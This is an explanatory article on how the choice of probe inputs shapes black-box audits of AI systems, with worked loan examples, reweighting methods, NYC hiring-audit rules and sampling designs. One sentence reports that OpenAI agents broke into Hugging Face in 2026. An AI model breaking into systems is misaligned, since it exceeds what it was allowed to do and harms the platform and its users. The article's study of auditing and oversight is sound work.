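# How the choice of probe distribution shapes what black-box audits of AI systems reveal

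## Black-box audits and the inputs they depend on

A black-box audit is an assessment of an AI system by an auditor who can only send it inputs and read its answers. The auditor does not see the system's weights (the numbers set by training), code or training data. Auditors use these audits to check whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently, whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, or whether a company's claims about its product are true. They cannot send every possible input, so they have to select some, and a different selection can give a different result for the same system.

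### Who audits, and with what access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort auditors' access into four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor designs inputs and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the activations of some neurons or the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, training data and the developer's test results.

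An experiment from November 2026 comes close to the pure black-box case. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers hid flaws in clinical prediction models and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audit them. GPT-6 Astra had no access to weights, files or a network. Its only tool was a calculator with a function that accepted an array of inputs and returned the audited model's log-odds, a graded measure of the model's estimate of how likely an outcome is. Many outsiders get less information than this. A lender's website, for example, may return only yes or no, which gives far less information per query.

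Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish auditors by their relationship to the company. Internal auditors belong to it, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, including regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, are not paid by it. An auditor's access tends to depend on their role. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list white-box access as typical for internal teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, grey- or white-box for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers, civil society and ordinary users. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes regulators as having less access: its typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator or incident-response team that arrives after the fact and needs the model holder's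 cooperation to get more access.

As of December 2025, most professional evaluators of the most capable models worked with the same public access as ordinary users, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators commonly get days rather than weeks to test a model; two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case with less than black-box access. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers spent six days on the only external investigation, and they could not query the main model involved.

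Companies have reasons to limit auditors' access. Deeper access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture. Supervising auditors also takes staff time. Companies can sometimes withhold trade secrets legally, and Cen and Alur quote California's privacy act, which lets businesses omit them from risk assessments. Some third-party auditors don't tell the company about the audit, so they have only the access the public has. Demand for auditors is growing. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to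 finish.

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can do with queries alone. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. They argue that it provides evidence about the system people will use, lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen, and allows the same audit to work on many models without examining their internals. Casper and colleagues respond that there are so many possible inputs that evaluators must use rules of thumb to decide which are relevant, so the results reflect the biases of whoever designed the inputs.

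Goyal and colleagues have since measured part of the trade-off on small simulated classifiers. In one task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's estimating network was large enough, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries did not help with a second task, detecting a dishonest developer who returned the model's answer to some other input. A detector that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many it saw. The number and choice of inputs therefore matter a great deal for a claim about outputs, provided the developer returns the model's real answers to those inputs.

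### Notation

An auditor sends the audited system *f* an input *x*, called a probe, and observes the answer *f*(*x*). A score *h*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) turns the answer into a number for the behaviour of interest. In the simplest case, *h* is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not, so somebody has to be able to judge whether it occurred.

The target distribution *P* is the distribution of inputs the auditor wants to make a claim about, usually the inputs the system receives in real use. The probe distribution *Q* is the distribution the auditor's probes are drawn from. Every audit has a *Q*, even if no one chose it. A tester who types forty questions off the top of her head is sampling from a distribution, though she could not write it down. The query budget *n* is the number of probes the auditor has the resources or permission to send.

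An auditor who wants to know how often the behaviour occurs in real use is after the average of *h* under *P*:

$$\theta_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[h(x, f(x))]$$

What the auditor can compute directly is the average over the probes:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, f(x_i)), \qquad x_i \sim Q$$

As *n* grows, this average converges to $\theta_Q$, the value under the probe distribution. A larger budget reduces the random scatter around $\theta_Q$ but does not change the distance between $\theta_Q$ and $\theta_P$. A language model can give different answers to the same probe, so the expectation is then taken over answers as well as probes.

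### A loan model with one bad group

Take an invented example. A loan model wrongly rejects 50% of self-employed applicants under 25 and 1% of everyone else. Suppose that an auditor can recognise a wrong rejection, and that the probes within each of these two groups resemble the real applicants in it, so that only the mix of groups varies. If the young self-employed make up a share *q* of the probes, the expected error rate is

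$$0.50\,q + 0.01\,(1 - q) = 0.01 + 0.49\,q$$

The auditor can choose from three sets of probes. The first consists of real applications, 2% of which come from young self-employed people. The second is a grid that gives equal weight to 20 combinations of age and employment, so this group makes up 5%. Testers who suspect that the model handles irregular incomes badly wrote the third, in which the group makes up 40%.

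| Source of probes | Share from the group | Error rate | Chance that 30 random probes include a wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applications | 2% | 2.0% | 45% |
| Even grid over 20 cells | 5% | 3.5% | 65% |
| Testers' set | 40% | 20.6% | 99.9% |

The model is the same in every row, but only the real applications give the rate at which applicants are wrongly rejected. A bigger budget would not correct the testers' figure. With 10,000 probes they would get 20.6%, give or take 0.8 points, which is a precise estimate of the error rate on their own test set. An auditor who knows both mixes can correct for the mismatch by reweighting. However, the 2.0% rate hides the fact that half of all wrong rejections fall on one applicant in fifty, a pattern the testers would notice within minutes.

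### Five questions an audit may ask

Which of the three sets is best depends on what the auditor wants to know. Audits ask at least five different things:

1. How often does a behaviour occur? The answer is $\theta_P$, or the same average for some part of *P*.
2. Can it occur at all? One probe with *h* = 1 settles the matter.
3. How does behaviour vary over the input space? The auditor wants a map of *f* or *h* across many kinds of input.
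4. Why did one decision come out as it did? Here the interest is in how *f* behaves around a single input.
5. Do two systems differ? The auditor compares the answers of *f* with those of another system, or of an earlier version of *f*.

Engineers who test safety-critical machines define separate tasks for finding out whether a system can fail and estimating how often it does. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance, calls the search for any failing input "falsification". The definition of falsification doesn't refer to *P*, the distribution of situations in the real environment, so the auditor may search wherever failures seem likely. Estimating the probability of failure requires a model of *P*. The survey also describes a mixed task, finding the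 most likely failure, in which the auditor searches freely but ranks the failures found by their probability under *P*.

Software engineering has long faced the same tension. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compare operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs from the distribution expected in operation and waits for failures, with debug testing, in which the tester looks for them. They judge each method by how reliable a program becomes once programmers have fixed every failure that testing exposed. Neither method was better in general. For some programs, the technique that is best at finding failures does not produce the most reliable software, because the failures it finds rarely occur in operation.

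In the loan example, a sample of 30 real applications would contain no wrong rejections more than half the time, so it is a poor way to find out whether the model can make this error. Real applications are also a poor way to find out where the errors occur. Among 1,000 of them, about 20 come from the young self-employed, and the auditor could place that group's error rate only within about 22 points either side of 50%. The even grid supplies 50 probes for each of the 20 combinations, which narrows the margin to about 14 points. The testers' set uses 400 probes for this one group, which narrows its margin to 5 points but leaves only 600 probes for the other nineteen. That allocation is worthwhile only if the testers guessed correctly where the errors are.

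Suppose a self-employed woman of 23 asks why the model turned her down. The auditor would start with copies of her file, changing one or two entries in each, rather than with a thousand other applicants or an even grid. One copy might give her the same income from a salaried job, and another might keep her job but make her 26. These probes may show that her age was decisive, but they can't show how many others are rejected for the same reason, because they all lie in one small region of the input space.

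*Q* departs furthest from real use when an audit compares two systems. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test to check which model an API is serving. The auditor collects answers from a reference model and from the API over a chosen distribution of prompts, then tests whether both sets could have the same source. (That paper uses *P* and *Q* for the output distributions of the two systems, not for distributions of inputs.) Some prompts reveal differences between models far better than others. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for what they call border inputs, on which two possible first tokens (words or pieces of words) are almost tied as the model's top choice. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, as low as it will go. The model then gives the same token every time on an ordinary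 prompt, and a small change to its weights goes unnoticed, but on a border input the slightest change can break the tie. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on ordinary inputs and, for almost every kind of change, maximally detectable on tied ones.

An auditor can find such inputs without inside knowledge of the model. Chauvin and colleagues send random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. Their test costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier black-box methods. In the loan example, the equivalent inputs would be applicants on the borderline between approval and rejection. Testing the model on them would quickly reveal an unannounced update but would be useless for estimating the model's usual error rate.

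*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) goes even further from ordinary use, with requests such as "Name a smell", each to be answered in one word. Forty answers identify which of 94 language models is replying with 92.5% accuracy, against about 1% by chance. The choice of questions matters here too. Ten questions chosen for their ability to tell models apart, each asked twice, reach 81%, while ten random ones from the same pool reach 67.5%. Parikh then checked 96 endpoints, each a particular provider's version of an open model, in an audit that cost $7.20 in total. One endpoint that was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4. The audit only needed to identify the models, so it did not measure how well either one does the work that customers pay for.

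### Where probes come from

Records of real use are the obvious source for an audit that measures how often a behavior occurs. However, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists a system's logs and current prompts among the things available only to a grey-box investigator, so an outsider with pure black-box access often has to guess at *P* from surveys, public datasets or volunteers' conversations.

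Some laws prescribe where an audit's inputs come from. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. Cen and Alur explain that the auditor must use historical data from the tool's actual use unless there are too few for a statistically significant result. In that case, the auditor may use test data, which can include synthetic inputs. The rules give no guidance on how to construct test data, although different constructions could yield very different findings. They also forbid auditors to infer an applicant's missing race or sex, so people who left either field blank are excluded from the corresponding analysis. *Q* can therefore differ from *P* even when every record is genuine.

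An auditor who has no records to draw on, or who wants to map a system's behavior, can design probes that cover the input space, most simply with an even grid. Goyal and colleagues used a modest version of this approach in their fairness experiment, drawing half of every batch of queries from each of two groups regardless of the groups' shares of the population. This ensures that a small group is well sampled, but the overall average no longer describes a real population.

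Perturbations are probes made by altering some features of a real input, as with the rejected applicant's file. They stay close to the real case when the auditor changes little, but changing several features at once can produce a case that never occurs, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

People also write tests by hand, or have a language model generate them. Examples include the testers' loan cases, Parikh's one-word questions and the "sock puppet" audits that Cen and Alur mention, in which programs pose as users of an online platform. Frankl and colleagues point out that debug testing's ability to find faults depends on whether the tester's assumptions about those faults are true, and the same applies to these probes. Prompts from real users, handwritten tests and deliberate attacks can give quite different pictures of the same language model.

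In adversarial search, an algorithm chooses the probes, so the audit doesn't rely on a person's hunches. In the methods that Corso and colleagues survey, a cost function measures how close the system came to failing, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft in a simulated encounter, and the algorithm uses it to steer later probes towards worse outcomes. The probe distribution shifts as the search goes on, so the share of probes that fail depends on how good the algorithm is and how long it ran. If a search produces 300 collisions in 1,000 simulated flights, many of the collisions may be nearly identical, and the 30% rate is not an estimate of how often aircraft will collide.

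## When probes differ from real use: the size of the error and how to correct it

An audit's estimate can miss the true rate in real use for two unrelated reasons:

$$\hat{\theta} - \theta_P = \underbrace{(\hat{\theta} - \theta_Q)}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{(\theta_Q - \theta_P)}_{\text{gap}}$$

Sampling noise is the error that comes from which probes the auditor happens to draw. If *h* is always 0 or 1 and the probes are drawn independently, the noise's typical size, called the standard error, is $\sqrt{\theta_Q(1-\theta_Q)/n}$. Using four times as many probes therefore halves the noise but doesn't change the gap.

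In the loan example, the even grid converges on an error rate of 3.45%, while the true rate is 1.98%. With 30 probes, the noise is about 3.3 points, more than twice the 1.47-point gap between those rates. The two are equal at around 150 probes, and beyond that the gap is the larger source of error. A sample of just 90 real applications has a typical error of about 1.5 points, about the same as an unlimited number of uncorrected grid probes.

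### How large the gap can get

The total variation distance measures how far apart *P* and *Q* are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs *A*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. If the score *h* lies between 0 and 1, the distance limits the gap:

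$$|\theta_Q - \theta_P| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Turning *P* into *Q* requires moving a share of the probability equal to TV from some inputs to others. Each unit moved changes the average by at most 1, and by less if the model behaves similarly on the old and new inputs.

Suppose again that the probes within each group of loan applicants resemble the real applicants in it. Compared with the real mix, the even grid moves 3% of the probability from the large group to the young self-employed, so the distance is 0.03 and the gap can be at most 3 points. The two groups' error rates differ by 0.49, so the actual gap is 0.03 × 0.49, or 1.47 points. For the testers' set, the distance is 0.38 and the gap is 0.38 × 0.49, or 18.6 points.

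The bound helps when inputs fall into a few groups of known size, but it is much less useful for free text. Two lists with no prompt in common are at distance 1, even if one only paraphrases the other, and any error would satisfy a bound of 1. To apply the bound to free text, the auditor would first have to sort the prompts by topic or type of user, and then assume that those in the same category are interchangeable.

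Fairness audits compare two averages rather than estimating one. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, prove that such a comparison can be wrong by the full distance between the auditor's distribution and the real one. Their simplest metric is demographic parity, the absolute difference between two groups' approval rates. They construct a case in which each applicant has a group membership *a*, a flag *b* and a score *c* spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the applicants belong to the protected group (*a* = 1), and neither the flag nor the score depends on the group. The model is

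$$M = (1-b)\cdot\mathbf{1}[c > \tfrac{1}{2}] + b\cdot a$$

It approves unflagged applicants from any group if their score exceeds one half, and flagged applicants only if they belong to the protected group.

In real use nobody has the flag, so the model approves half of each group and the true difference is 0. An auditor who does not know this sends probes, a share α of which carry the flag. The total variation distance between the probes and real use is α. The model approves every flagged applicant in the protected group and rejects every flagged applicant in the other, so the approval rates are (1 − α)/2 + α and (1 − α)/2, and the auditor reports a difference of α. If a tenth of the probes carry the flag, a model that treats real applicants evenly appears to favour the protected group by ten percentage points. Conversely, if the flag occurs in real use but not among the probes, the auditor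 misses a real difference.

The error in a fairness metric can exceed α, because the metric averages within each group, and a given shift has a larger effect on the average of a small group. Suppose the protected group makes up a tenth of applicants, and half of the auditor's probes for this group describe a kind of person who never applies. The distance between *P* and *Q* is only 0.05, but the estimate of the group's approval rate could be off by 0.5.

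Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also used census data, because an experiment with an invented model can show only that such errors are possible. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its true demographic parity difference between men and women was 0.01. An auditor who used real census records from another state instead would have misjudged the difference by about 0.13 on average. With a maximum tolerable difference of 0.2, data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have led the auditor to the wrong conclusion about the model.

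They also simulated an auditor who knows only which values each attribute can take and picks each attribute's value independently at random. As the number of probes grew, this auditor's estimate settled on a wrong value.

### Reweighting the probes

An auditor who knows both distributions can remove the gap by counting some probes more heavily than others. The importance weight of a probe is its probability under *P* divided by its probability under *Q*:

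$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}, \qquad \hat{\theta}_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,h(x_i, f(x_i))$$

A kind of input that is twice as common among the probes as in real use gets a weight of one half. The method works because *Q*(*x*) cancels when one takes the average over all possible draws:

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x, f(x)) = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x, f(x)) = \theta_P$$

With 1,000 probes from the testers' set, the expected counts are these:

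| Group | Probes | Wrong rejections | Weight | Weighted rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young self-employed | 400 | 200 | 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05 | 10.0 |
| Everyone else | 600 | 6 | 0.98 / 0.60 = 1.63 | 9.8 |

The weighted total is 19.8 per 1,000, or 1.98%, which is the true rate. The unweighted figure was 20.6%.

Reweighting usually costs some precision. The 400 probes from the young self-employed now count for as much as 20 ordinary ones, and the other 600 have to stand in for the remaining 980. The effective sample size expresses the loss:

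$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

The testers' set has an effective sample size of about 624, or 62% of its actual size. The even grid, whose mix is much closer to real use, keeps 98%. In a large sample, the fraction kept approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ², the chi-squared divergence of *P* from *Q*, is the average of (*w* − 1)² over the probes. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) uses the same factor, 1 + χ², to bound the variance of a reweighted estimate.

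The effective sample size is a rough guide because its formula contains only the weights. It describes the loss of precision well for a behaviour unrelated to an applicant's group, but it overstates the loss for wrong rejections. The reweighted testers' estimate has a standard error of 0.40 points, slightly smaller than the 0.44 points from 1,000 real applications, because the testers used many of their probes on the group in which half the errors occur.

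Weights can correct an estimate only if every kind of input that occurs under *P* is also possible under *Q* (the overlap condition). Otherwise the auditor would have to divide by zero. In practice, weighting can fail even when this condition holds, if some inputs are rare under *Q*. Suppose that the young self-employed make up 0.1% of the probes instead of 40%, and the auditor sends 200. The chance that none of the 200 comes from this group is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. The auditor's estimate will then be around 1%, half the true rate, and weights cannot correct it because there are no answers from the group to multiply.

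The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, because all 200 probes have the same weight and the formula returns the maximum of 200. The only sign is that the weights average 0.98 rather than 1, since 2% of the real population is missing. The other 18% of audits include at least one young self-employed applicant, who has a weight of 20. A single wrong rejection of such an applicant adds 10 points to the estimate. The method is still correct on average over thousands of audits, but the estimate from a single audit can be far off.

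More probes from the missing group, the young self-employed, would solve the problem. An auditor who can't get these probes can still report a range for the overall rate of wrong rejections, without assuming anything about how the model treats that group. The group makes up 2% of real applicants, so its wrong rejections add between 0 and 2 percentage points to the overall rate, which therefore lies between about 1% and 3%, apart from sampling noise.

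The weights are also hard to find, because nobody knows the exact probability of a particular loan file, let alone of a particular sentence typed into a chatbot. Auditors therefore weight by group, as in the table, and assume that the probes in each group are typical of real cases in that group. But testers looking for faults may invent freelancers with stranger incomes than real ones have. If the model wrongly rejects 80% of these invented applicants but only 50% of the real ones, the reweighted estimate is 2.6% instead of 2.0%, and auditors could not detect the mistake from the calculation. In an adaptive audit, where earlier answers determine later probes, *Q* also changes during the audit, so the weights have to change with it.

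### When the target is unknown, disputed or changing

All of this assumes that the auditor knows *P*, which outsiders often do not. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that even an auditor who deliberately departs from the real distribution to get a more precise estimate has to know that distribution.

Partial knowledge of who uses a system still helps. If the auditor of the loan model knows only that the young self-employed make up between 1% and 4% of applicants, she can use the error rates she measured for the two groups to calculate that the overall rate is between 1.5% and 3.0%. That is precise enough for many decisions. If it isn't, she should find out more about who applies for loans rather than send more probes.

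Sometimes the facts are clear but people disagree about which population matters. The lender may want to count everyone who applied, while a consumer group may object that this leaves out young freelancers who don't apply because they expect a refusal. Statistics can't settle this disagreement, but the auditor can publish the two groups' error rates of 50% and 1% separately, so that each side can weight them as it thinks right.

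Separate rates also stay useful for longer. If the lender starts advertising to freelancers and the group's share triples to 6%, the overall error rate rises to 3.9% even though the model hasn't changed. An auditor can quickly calculate the new total from the old group rates, provided the advertising hasn't also changed the kind of freelancer who applies.

The company usually knows more about *P* than anyone else, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a way to use that knowledge without exposing customers' records. The company runs the model on its own data instead of answering the auditor's queries. It then either adds random noise to each column or trains a generator that produces synthetic records with the same relationships between group, outcome and prediction. The auditor calculates the fairness metric from the released dataset. Both methods satisfy differential privacy, which limits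 how much any one person's record can affect what the company releases.

In their experiments on two census datasets, synthetic records generated at a fairly weak privacy setting gave much smaller errors than attribute values picked at random. Stronger privacy made the estimates less accurate. The auditor must also place a good deal of trust in the company, which now supplies both the inputs and the answers. This is worrying because auditors in Goyal and colleagues' experiment were poor at detecting a developer who returned false answers. A more cautious auditor could ask the company only for the proportions of each group, send her own probes and reweight the results herself.

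### One audit for many populations

A lender that operates in fifty states has fifty target distributions, and a regulator may want an error rate for each. Wu and colleagues ask how many queries an auditor needs to estimate all *m* rates at once, each to within ε. With no restriction on how the populations relate to one another, the answer is at least on the order of

$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

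For fifty populations and a margin of 5 points, *m*/ε² is 20,000, though the exact requirement also depends on a constant that this expression leaves out.

The proof uses populations that each consist of a single question found in no other population. The model gets each question wrong slightly more or slightly less than half the time, and a separate coin toss for each question decides which. The auditor therefore learns nothing about one question from the answers to another, and has to repeat every question about 1/ε² times to tell whether its error rate is above or below half. Asking only for the error rate of the worst-treated population would not help, because the auditor does not know in advance which one that is and still has to examine them all.

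Real populations usually share most of their kinds of input, and then one set of probes can serve for all of them. The auditor draws the probes from a single distribution *q* and reweights the same answers once for each population. The cost depends on how well *q* covers the population it fits worst. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ²-radius, which is the smallest worst-case divergence that any choice of *q* can achieve:

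$$V = \inf_q \max_i \chi^2(p_i \,\|\, q)$$

They prove that the number of queries needed is then at most on the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where δ is the accepted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε. To keep a few very large weights from ruining a result, their method divides the probes into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages.

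Suppose that the share of young self-employed applicants ranges from 1% to 10% across the fifty states, and that applicants within each group are alike everywhere. The best single set of probes draws 5.5% from the young self-employed, which gives a *V* of about 0.04. The worst-fitting state then needs only about 4% more probes than it would if *V* were 0. The number of probes needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of states, and Wu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general. The saving depends heavily on applicants being alike within groups. The income model trained in California is a reason for caution, because it gave very different fairness results on other states' populations.

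If there are infinitely many possible populations, the auditor can choose a finite list so that every population is close in total variation distance to some population on the list. She estimates the rates for the listed populations and uses the total variation bound to limit the error for the others. Wu and colleagues also show that the dependence on *V* is unavoidable for auditors who draw independent probes from one fixed distribution, as long as no population puts far more weight than *q* does on extremely rare inputs. Whether this holds without that condition is an open problem. All their results assume that the auditor knows the target populations.

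### New York City's rules for hiring audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Local Law 144 allows auditors to use test data only when there are too few historical records of the tool's use. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates a category's impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people in that category by the rate for the most selected category. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

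An auditor who uses historical data sends no new probes, but takes past applicants as the inputs and the tool's recorded decisions as the answers. If the records are the employer's own, *Q* stays close to *P* unless the mix of applicants has changed. In the rule's three examples, an employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' historical data or on test data. An agency with six months of records, too few for a statistically significant audit, may use test data or combine its records with those of other users. An employer with three years of sufficient records may use its own data or a pool to which it has contributed, but not test data. The rule does not define "statistically significant". Cen and Alur note that auditors may also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose it.

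The rule therefore generally favors real applicants over invented ones, but it gives an employer's own applicants no priority over other employers' applicants. Suppose one employer considers 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Its impact ratio for women is 0.60, well below the 0.80 that US agencies use as a rough sign of discrimination. The vendor pools these records with those of other employers, where the tool selected 50% of 1,000 men and 50% of 1,000 women. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and the first employer may publish it because it contributed its data. The pooled ratio is calculated correctly, but it describes the applicants to all these employers rather than the people who apply to the first one.

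An auditor may also omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the published summary must justify the omission and give the category's size and selection rate. In one of the rule's worked examples, 41 of the 2,584 applicants in the table by race, or 1.6%, are Native American or Alaska Native. The example includes their ratio, but an auditor could have left it out.

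Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which the remaining 9% used. Some test data had little to do with the tools. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator in Python. Such an audit never probes the tool, so the choice of *Q* cannot affect the result. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with enough of them each impact ratio will approach 1 whatever the real tool does.

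Historical data had problems too. Readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report, which matters because employers set different cut-off scores for the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers. They think the reports of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably share some underlying analyses. Pooling data across employers could explain this.

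Missing information about applicants was even more common. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had. The results therefore describe only applicants who gave this information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assigning all the applicants with missing data to one category at a time, first as if the tool had rejected them all and then as if it had selected them all. Under the less favourable assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.80, which they describe as an extreme case. When they instead spread these applicants across categories in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

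The same method gives a very wide range for the rule's worked example, which leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. The tool selected 18 of the 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, or 44%. If all 250 belonged to this category, the category's true selection rate could be anywhere from 6% to 92%, depending on how many of them were selected. More realistic assumptions would make the range much narrower, but the auditor would need evidence for them, such as a follow-up survey of applicants who left the fields blank.

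It is hard to judge how the law has affected hiring, partly because so few audits are public. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may have had no duty to publish one, since employers have wide latitude to decide whether their software counts as an automated employment decision tool. Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 published audits in which the city had found one problem, and they found at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city has since agreed to strengthen its checks, including by requesting demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. By November 2026 the department had more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try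 This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory the automated hiring tools they use.

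## Designs that spread probes over the input space

Engineers had to choose probes carefully long before there were AI systems to audit. A program that simulates a reactor accident or the flow of air over a wing can take hours for a single run, so its users can try only a few sets of inputs. Statisticians call the study of how to choose these inputs the design of computer experiments. Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, list several goals that an auditor would recognise, such as estimating an average over a distribution of inputs, building a faster approximation of the program and finding bugs. The classical designs fix all the probes in advance, unlike adaptive audits.

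### One change at a time, or every combination

Koehler and Owen warn that taking an ordinary input and changing one feature at a time can mislead whenever inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the auditor of the loan model starts with a salaried applicant of 40. She changes the age to 23, and the model approves the file. She then restores the age and makes the applicant self-employed, and the model approves that file too. Because she never sends a file with both changes, she cannot find the group in which the model wrongly rejects half of all applicants.

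In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much testing one change at a time can miss. They gave four small open models photographs with a question about each. They altered each photograph in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways (typing errors, for example), then tested all 400 pairings of an altered photograph with an altered question. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, answered 540 and 658 of the 1,500 questions correctly under every change applied alone. These models got 26% to 29% of those questions wrong under at least one pairing. In one case, a slight blur and a few garbled characters each left the correct answer, "black", unchanged, but together they changed it to "brown". The models failed on fewer than 0.6% of the combined inputs, so their average accuracy would have looked excellent. About 90% of the failures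 recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, which rules out chance as the main cause.

A full grid avoids this problem by including every combination, but it needs *k*^*p* probes to cover *k* values for each of *p* inputs. With five values per input, five inputs need 3,125 probes and ten inputs need nearly ten million. Many of these probes are also nearly the same. In the five-input grid, each input takes only five values, and any two inputs have only 25 different pairs of values, each of which appears in 125 probes. As Koehler and Owen point out, this repetition is especially wasteful if the output depends strongly on just one or two of the inputs.

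### Latin hypercube sampling

McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced a cheaper design in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, which appeared in 1979 and again, as a reprint, in 2000. A Latin hypercube sample of *n* probes covers the whole range of every input, however many inputs there are. The auditor constructs it as follows:

1. Divide the range of each input into *n* intervals that are equally likely under the target distribution.
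2. For each input separately, shuffle the numbers from 1 to *n*.
3. Give the first probe the interval that comes first in each shuffled list, the second probe the interval that comes second, and so on.
4. Draw a random value from each chosen interval, according to the input's distribution within it.

This example uses four probes and two inputs, age and income. Suppose a quarter of applicants fall into each age band (18–29, 30–41, 42–55, and 56 or over) and a quarter into each income band (under $20,000, $20,000–40,000, $40,000–70,000, and over $70,000). The shuffles put the age bands in the order 2, 4, 1, 3 and the income bands in the order 4, 2, 3, 1.

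| Probe | Age band | Income band | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 36 | $88,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 61 | $31,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 23 | $52,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 47 | $14,000 |

Every band appears exactly once in its column. A grid over the same bands would take 16 probes. Adding a third input would increase the grid to 64 probes, but the Latin hypercube sample would still need only four, with one more shuffled column.

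If each input is expressed as a percentile running from 0 to 1, the value of input *j* in probe *i* is

$$x_i^j = \frac{\pi_j(i) - u_i^j}{n}$$

where $\pi_j$ is the shuffle for that input and $u_i^j$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

McKay and colleagues tried Latin hypercube sampling on SOLA-PLOOP, a Los Alamos program for studying reactor safety. It simulated the pressure in a water-filled pipe during the 20 milliseconds after a rupture. Four inputs were uncertain: the rate at which the water turned to steam, a drag coefficient, the number of bubbles and the roughness of the pipe. They estimated the average pressure with three methods, each using 16 runs. The first drew inputs at random, the second drew one set of inputs from each combination of the high and low halves of the four ranges, and the third used a Latin hypercube sample. They repeated this 50 times to see how much the estimates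 varied. All three methods gave the right pressure on average, but the standard deviation of the Latin hypercube estimates was roughly a quarter of that for random sampling. Random sampling would need about 16 times as many runs, or 256, to be equally precise.

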